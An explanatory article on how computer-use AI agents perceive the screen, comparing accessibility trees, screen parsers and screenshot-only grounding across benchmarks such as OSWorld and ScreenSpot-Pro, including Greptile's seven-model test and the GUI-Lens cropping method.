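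On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra's average score, which includes partial credit, rose from 68.8% to 72.4%. The model fully completed 35 of the 108 tasks, up from 34.

The models differed widely in how often they chose accessibility requests, which made up 80% of GPT-5.4's use of the desktop tools, 68% of Grok's and 51% of Gemini's, but only 6% of Claude's. GPT-5.4, Grok and Gemini sometimes used screenshots only to look at the screen and acted through the accessibility tree. In one task in the image editor GIMP, the tree did not show a value that GPT-5.4 had just typed. The model took a screenshot, saw the value, and pressed OK through the tree.

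These differences are a reason to let the model choose, but Wang and colleagues did not compare that approach with a fixed order like Tactile's. No published test seems to compare the two systems on the same tasks.

### Rebuilding the list from pixels

Some programs have almost nothing in their accessibility trees. In the tree for the game-development program Godot, Chi and colleagues found only the buttons that close, minimise and enlarge the window. For such a program, a screen parser can build a list of controls from the screenshot instead.

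OmniParser, by Lu and colleagues, does this in four steps:

1. A detection model draws boxes around things that look clickable. Lu and colleagues trained it on about 67,000 web screenshots, with boxes taken from the pages' code.
2. Text-recognition software finds the words on the screen.
3. The program merges the two sets of boxes, removes those that overlap by more than 90%, and numbers the rest.
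4. Another model writes a short description of each icon.

The main model then receives a Set-of-Mark image and a text list, much as it would with a real accessibility tree. This method raised GPT-4V's accuracy on ScreenSpot, an early grounding benchmark, from 16.2% to 73.0%. The parser can still miss many controls, as its newer version did in GUI-360°.

A parsed list can bring back errors that a correct tree would prevent. Lu and colleagues give three examples:

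- **A box of the wrong size.** The task was to click the word "MORE", but the parser had put it in a larger block of text. The centre of that block was outside the target, so the click missed even though the model had chosen the box containing the word.
- **A wrong description.** The parser described a three-dot menu button as a loading indicator. The description model sees each icon cut out of the screenshot, without its surroundings.
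- **Identical entries.** A list of alarms had seven similar switches, and GPT-4V chose the wrong one. A tree might have shown which alarm each switch belonged to.

Parsers also don't get a sensible element order from the program. Chi and colleagues ordered detected elements with t-SNE, which turns two-dimensional positions into a sequence while keeping neighbours close together. This consistently worked better than a random order, and usually better than sorting by position.

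Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that parsing should supplement the tree, not replace it. Cua, which develops CUA Driver, takes a similar approach. It no longer maintains its separate Set-of-Mark package, but offers an optional add-on for the driver that combines an OmniParser detector with text recognition.

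## Do the strongest models of 2026 still need the tree?

The strongest models of late 2026 hit most small controls from a screenshot alone, and they complete most OSWorld tasks without an accessibility tree. When the software company Greptile ran old and new models in the same agent, the tree more than doubled the weaker models' scores but barely changed the strongest models' scores. The tree may still save time or prevent some errors, but few researchers have measured this with current models.

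### Small targets from pixels alone

When ScreenSpot-Pro, the test of small targets in professional software, came out in 2025, the best model hit 18.9% of the targets, as SK notes in *How Should an LLM See a Computer?* (2026). In November 2026, the *NorthCUA Technical Report* listed a score of 93.3% for NorthCUA-Pro, the largest of three open models from the Chinese company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng. The model saw each full screenshot once and could not zoom in.

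| ScreenSpot-Pro targets | Number | Nano (9 billion parameters) | Mini (35 billion) | Pro (397 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,581 | 72.9% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| Under 16 pixels | 88 | 53.4% | 85.2% | 92.1% |
| 16 to 31 pixels | 1,079 | 72.4% | 92.1% | 92.4% |
| 32 pixels or more | 414 | 78.3% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Icons | 604 | 55.0% | 88.6% | 90.2% |
| Text | 977 | 84% | 95% | 95% |

Sizes refer to the shorter side of the target's box, so a long menu label 20 pixels high counts as 20 pixels. The text scores are derived from the overall and icon scores. Pro's seemingly large lead over Mini on the smallest targets is only six hits.

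Nano's main weakness is icons, and their size doesn't explain it. Nano hit 85% of text targets of 16 to 31 pixels but only 53% of icons in the same size range. It probably often fails to recognise what an icon does.

The number of parameters doesn't explain the scores either. Mini scores within a point of Pro with less than a tenth of the parameters. Kimi-K3, a general-purpose Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 67.7% in the NorthCUA team's tests. Among the other models in their comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 88.1%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 81.2%.

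NorthCUA's scores may overstate how well the models would do in unfamiliar software. One of the team's examples is the Legato Slide button in a virtual bass guitar, whose small symbol gives little hint of its function. The training data for Nano and Mini included a labelled picture of this button, which is also a target in ScreenSpot-Pro, on a different screen. The team presents this as a success for training on software manuals, but it also means the models were trained on at least one control from the test.

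On OSWorld-G, a grounding benchmark with 564 cases, NorthCUA-Pro's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is much smaller, at 91.0% to 89.9%. The 91.0% is the best of three NorthCUA runs, and the lowest, at 89.4%, is below Opus 5.5's score.

### Training on where controls are

The NorthCUA team further trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on about 40,000 single clicks with known targets and more than 4 million steps from recorded tasks. The public Qwen3.5 model of Mini's size scores 64.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, 28 points below Mini. The team doesn't report how much of that gain came from each type of data.

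For ordinary controls, the grounding examples pair a screenshot with a description and a position. For specialised ones, the team took the description from the program's manual and the position from the image. The model doesn't have the manual when it clicks, so it has to rely on what it learned in training to interpret the symbol.

In *Seg2Click*, Wang and Huang (2026) trained models to mark the whole area where a click would work instead of writing a pair of coordinates. For the Save button, the ideal answer is a filled rectangle of 80 by 28 pixels. The model gives every pixel a probability, and software keeps the pixels with a probability of at least 0.5, finds the largest connected area and clicks its centre. With Qwen3.5, each image patch produces 1,024 scores, one for every pixel in a 32 by 32 square, so the edges of the marked area can fall inside a patch.

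The smallest targets in Wang and Huang's test cover at most 0.01% of the screen, which is a square about 29 pixels wide on a 3840 by 2160 display. When they replaced a base model of 0.8 billion parameters with one of 9 billion, accuracy on these targets rose from 9.3% (24 of 259) to 23.2% (60 of 259). Both versions marked areas, so this gain came from the larger model.

Marking areas added much less. With the smaller base model, overall accuracy rose from 42.8% for written coordinates to 44.3% for marked areas, or 24 more hits in 1,581. The version that marked areas also had three times as many trainable parameters, so the change of format may not explain even that gain.

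NorthCUA-Nano also starts from the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and writes ordinary coordinates. It scored 72.9%, compared with 55.2% for Wang and Huang's model of the same size. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different data and training methods, but the gap fits the earlier evidence that writing coordinates as digits is a minor obstacle for a model with enough suitable training.

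### Looking again at an enlarged crop

A developer can also improve a model's aim without training it, by letting it look at part of the screen again. Suppose the model picks out the region around the Save dialog from *x* = 740 to 1220 and *y* = 480 to 750. Software cuts out this region and enlarges it four times, to 1920 by 1080 pixels. The Save button now measures 320 by 112 pixels, and its centre is at (1216, 584). If the crop starts at (*x*₀, *y*₀) and ends at (*x*₁, *y*₁), and the enlarged image is *w* pixels wide and *h* high, software converts a click at (*u*, *v*) back to the screen with

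*x* = *x*₀ + *u*(*x*₁ − *x*₀)/*w*

*y* = *y*₀ + *v*(*y*₁ − *y*₀)/*h*

This gives x = 740 + 1216 × 480/1920 = 1044 and y = 480 + 584 × 270/1080 = 626, the centre of the button. An eight-pixel error in the enlarged image moves the click only two pixels on the screen.

*GUI-Lens* applies this idea in several rounds. The model chooses a region, and a second call to the same model checks whether the target is inside it. If the check fails, the model starts again from the full screen. If it passes, the model can choose a smaller region or propose a click, which it also checks. Many earlier methods centred the crop on the model's first guess, so a bad guess could leave the target outside the crop.

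| Model | Test | Direct click | With GUI-Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | All of ScreenSpot-Pro | 7.5% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | All of ScreenSpot-Pro | 26.6% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | All of ScreenSpot-Pro | 57.4% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | All of ScreenSpot-Pro | 74.8% | 87.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100 targets | 82% | 80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 targets | 96% | 95% |

Cropping helps most when the model would otherwise receive a greatly shrunk image. Gemma-4-31B receives about 0.65 megapixels, less than a tenth of the pixels in a 3840 by 2160 screenshot. GPT-5.5 can receive that screenshot at full size, which means many of its gains from cropping must come from something other than restored detail.

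One of GPT-6.1 Sol's errors suggests that the model can misclick when an icon covers too few of its 32-pixel patches. It missed a 23-pixel-wide icon in all three attempts, then hit it in all three when the researchers enlarged the screenshot by half. Enlarging a full-size image adds no information, but it spreads the icon over more patches.

For most targets, though, GPT-6.1 Sol did not benefit from a second look. Cropping corrected two of its misses but turned three of its hits into misses. In those three cases, the final step did not have access to the reasoning from earlier rounds and picked a similar element, such as an original file instead of its copy.

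The extra time and expense depend on how often the model re-examines the screenshot. On 300 of the targets, a version with at most two crops and no checks raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 10.3 points and took 27% longer than a direct click. With checks included, raising the limit from two crops to four added only a third of a point to accuracy. The researchers had no figures for token use, so the monetary cost is unknown.

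Other methods make more calls to the model. *MHVF* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) has the model guess several places, examine an enlarged view of each, and score the candidates. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 23.6% to 53.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, but one click can require up to 29 model outputs. With the same method, GTA1-7B, which was already trained for clicking, gained 10 points on ScreenSpot-Pro but lost 3 on a test that covers several platforms.

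GPT-6.1 Sol's 96% is much higher than the 81.2% that the NorthCUA team measured. The GUI-Lens developers used only 100 targets, but they chose them to resemble the full set, and chance is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap. They also tried four answer formats and kept the best one for each model, but Sol scored at least 91% with all four, so the format can't explain the gap either. Other possible explanations include image size and reasoning settings.

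The answer format mattered far more for GPT-6 Luna. It hit 82% of the targets when it wrote pixel coordinates and 3% when it answered through a tool call. A developer who tried only the tool call could conclude that Luna needs the accessibility tree, even though changing the format would fix most of its misses.

GUI-Lens also gives the model a list of the text and controls that other software has detected in the screenshot, with their positions. The list is a rough substitute for an accessibility tree. Without it, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell 14 points and MiniMax-M3's fell about 7, but GPT-5.5's fell only 1 point, or three targets out of 300.

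### Greptile's test of seven models

Greptile sells AI tools that review and test code, including a testing agent called TREX. The company wanted to decide what TREX should receive from the screen, so SK compared three set-ups and published the results on 19 November 2026:

1. The model sees a screenshot and clicks by writing coordinates.
2. It also receives the accessibility tree, but still writes coordinates.
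3. It can also click by naming an element's ID.

Seven OpenAI models ran in the same agent on the same 172 OSWorld tasks. Each model had one attempt per task, with a limit of 50 steps and reasoning effort set to low. OSWorld's own programs scored the results.

| Model | Released | Score from screenshots alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 15.8% |
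| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 67.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | 59.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | 83.8% |

According to SK's summary, the tree and ID clicks more than doubled the weaker models' scores but barely changed the strongest models' scores. This agrees with the GUI-Lens result, although that test used detected controls instead of a real tree and measured single clicks instead of whole tasks.

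A model can double a low score and still fail most tasks. GPT-4.1 would double its 5.4% by completing only about nine more tasks. Doubling GPT-5.2's score would bring it to about 32%, less than half of what GPT-5.5 achieved from screenshots. For a developer who can choose the model, switching to a newer one helps much more than adding the tree.

Some of the older models' gains from the accessibility tree may have little to do with how well they recognize what is on the screen. If they gave coordinates for a shrunken copy of the screenshot, as GPT-5 often did in Jahin and Parvez's tests, scaling those coordinates back to the original size might have helped as much as the tree.

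GPT-6.1 Sol scored about 84% without the tree, so the tree could have added at most 16 points. With 172 tasks and one attempt at each, chance alone can easily shift a score like that by two or three points. The test is good evidence that the tree doesn't give Sol a large gain on these tasks, but it can't rule out a small gain or loss.

Luna's score shows that accurate clicking doesn't guarantee good results on whole tasks. Luna hit 82% of the GUI-Lens sample directly, while GPT-5.5 hit 75% of the full benchmark. Yet GPT-5.5 scored 8.5 points higher on the tasks in Greptile's test. The two grounding figures come from different samples and answer formats, so Luna may not click more accurately than GPT-5.5. But its lower task score probably has other causes, such as planning.

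Greptile has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells an agent built on this choice. OpenAI also promotes Greptile as a customer, in a case study that appears in Newsroom America's *Greptile Takes Bug Detection Beyond Code Review With GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and describes how Greptile uses OpenAI's models to test software. Neither interest clearly favours one set-up over another. The test has a larger limitation, which is that it includes no models from Anthropic, Google or the Chinese developers.

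The case study also describes testing, a job for which a tree alone would be unsafe. Greptile's chief executive, Daksh Gupta, gives the example of a button that disappears when someone views a website on an iPhone. A tree can list controls that the user can't see, so a testing agent also needs to look at the screen.

### Whole tasks from screenshots

OSWorld-Verified is a revised version of OSWorld, usually with 361 tasks. One of its official categories is for models that receive no accessibility tree and can't act through code. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in that category in a single run with a limit of 100 steps, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduced the official results on 7 August. The leader across all categories, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, scored 90.2%. The difference is about 15 tasks, so extra inputs, code and more elaborate agent software together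 had brought only a small advantage at the top.

In November, the *NorthCUA Technical Report* reported a score of 88.6% for NorthCUA-Pro. Its desktop agent sees only screenshots and acts with the mouse and keyboard. For comparison, people completed about 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld.

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 longer tasks, in which later steps depend on earlier ones. The next table lists the NorthCUA paper's figures for both benchmarks and ScreenSpot-Pro.

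| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, fully completed | OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthCUA-Pro | 93.3% | 88.6% | 30.6% | 66.8% |
| NorthCUA-Mini | 92.4% | 85.3% | 18.5% | 50.1% |
| NorthCUA-Nano | 72.9% | 78.9% | 13.0% | 45.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 81.0% | – | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 86.0% | 36.1% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | 83.2% | 27.3% | 62.7% |
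| Kimi-K3 | 67.7% | 84.8% | – | 58.3% |

Among the strongest models, accuracy on small targets is a poor predictor of success on whole tasks. Kimi-K3 trails NorthCUA-Mini by 25 points on ScreenSpot-Pro but by only half a point on OSWorld-Verified. Claude Fable 5.1 misses more than twice as many small targets as Mini but completes more than twice as many of the long tasks. Mini and Pro are less than a point apart on ScreenSpot-Pro, but Pro completes 33 of the long tasks and Mini 20.

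Better aim, with or without the tree's help, would therefore do little to prevent many of the remaining failures. The scores aren't perfectly comparable because developers tested their models with different software. The table also doesn't list every model's inputs on OSWorld 2.0, so some of those scores may not come from screenshots alone.

Results on OSWorld 2.0 are also harder to verify. As of 3 September, its maintainers had not updated their own leaderboard since 25 June, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). More recent figures come mostly from the models' developers, and some figures conflict. Steel.dev, a site that tracks these results, lists 66.1% with partial credit for Claude Fable 5, almost seven points below the figure in the NorthCUA paper.

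OpenAI reported a score of 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, measured 62.7% in its own run. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 71.4% at maximum reasoning effort, according to SK, but OpenAI ran it on an offline version of the benchmark, so the two models' scores aren't directly comparable.

### How much precise clicking does OSWorld require?

The research group Epoch AI examined the original OSWorld and found that its tasks are realistic but simple. Typical tasks include adding page numbers to a document and exporting a spreadsheet as a CSV file. Most need fewer than ten steps and take a person only a few minutes. Epoch AI also found that many don't require a graphical interface.

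An agent can often avoid a difficult click because OSWorld checks only the result. To export the spreadsheet, even an agent restricted to a mouse and keyboard could open a terminal with a keyboard shortcut and type a command. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 scored about the same on OSWorld with only code and the accessibility tools.

A high OSWorld score is weak evidence that a model clicks precisely. If a task required ten clicks on targets as hard as those in ScreenSpot-Pro, and NorthCUA-Pro never repaired a miss, it would get all ten right only about half the time. It completes 88.6% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, so most of its clicks there must be easier, unnecessary or repairable.

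The same weakness limits what OSWorld can show about the accessibility tree, so Greptile's result might have been different in software whose interface can't be bypassed that way.

Epoch AI also warns against comparing scores from different dates. A major update changed most of the task instructions, the maintainers have altered about 10% of them since, and about 10% of the tasks rely on live data from the web. Greptile's comparison avoids most of this problem because all seven models ran on the same 172 tasks in the same agent.

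### A crutch, or a cheaper and safer route?

These results may mean that the tree mainly compensated for poor vision. It greatly helped older OpenAI models in OSWorld's 2024 comparison and in GUI-360°, but the strongest model in Greptile's test gained almost nothing from it.

DSAgentBench fits this pattern less well, because its best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained about as much from the tree as far weaker models did. It completed only half the tasks from screenshots alone, so it had more room to improve than GPT-6.1 Sol had in Greptile's test. Task difficulty may affect the gain as much as the model's vision does.

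The other reading is that the tree is still useful because it makes an agent cheaper, faster or more reliable, even when the final score stays the same. The evidence differs for each of these advantages.

A tree can cost more than a screenshot. At GPT-6.1 Sol's patch size of 32 pixels, a 1920 by 1080 screenshot takes 60 × 34 = 2,040 visual tokens. The flat lists in Takeshita and colleagues' OSWorld test averaged 8,758 tokens, and their compressed version averaged 1,910. Sending a full list with every screenshot would therefore multiply the input several times. A compressed list takes about as many tokens as the screenshot, so it saves money only if the agent can skip some screenshots or finish in fewer steps.

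An agent's speed depends more on how many steps it takes than on how long it takes to place a click. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) reports that calls to the model for planning and reflection took up most of an agent's time, and that late steps could take three times as long as early ones. Even the best of the 16 agents it tested took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. Those agents are old now, but an agent still has to wait for the model at every step.

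Wang and colleagues' test of GPT-5.4 comes closest to measuring how the tree affects cost and speed in a recent model. The agent needed 16% more steps and 12% more input tokens without the accessibility tools, but it also needed 13% more steps without the screenshots. The agent seems to save steps by having both and using whichever suits each step.

OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra operate a computer by writing code instead of returning single mouse and keyboard actions, because one piece of code can save steps by combining several actions or repeating them in a loop. The code can use Playwright, a browser-automation library that can find a button by its type and name. An agent that finds buttons this way still relies on structured information about the page, even if its prompt contains no accessibility tree.

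A model that usually hits its target can still miss it on another attempt. The NorthCUA team ran Pro three times on the 564 cases in OSWorld-G. It was right every time on 489 and at least once on 530, so in 41 cases the same screenshot and instruction produced both right and wrong answers. In those cases, an element ID would remove only the errors where the model chose the right element but clicked in the wrong place.

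NorthCUA-Pro also has trouble detecting missing targets. When the requested control was absent from the screen, it correctly declined to click 76% of the time. In an agent, the other 24% could become clicks on something the user didn't ask for. A tree would help the agent notice that the control is missing, but only if it is complete.

None of these tests measures how often a strong model makes a harmful click with and without the tree. That rate matters more than a one- or two-point difference in task success when the neighbouring button deletes a file or submits a payment. Someone could measure it by repeating Greptile's comparison on longer tasks and recording unintended actions along with steps, tokens, time and the final score.

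SK notes that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can each still give the model an accessibility tree along with a screenshot, and let it click by position or by naming an element.

The tree is also least reliable in some of the software where vision models have the most trouble. ScreenSpot-Pro takes its small targets from specialised programs, and some such programs, like Godot, have almost nothing in their trees. If the bass guitar's Legato Slide button has no entry in the tree, a model that can't recognise its symbol won't find the button in either the screenshot or the tree.
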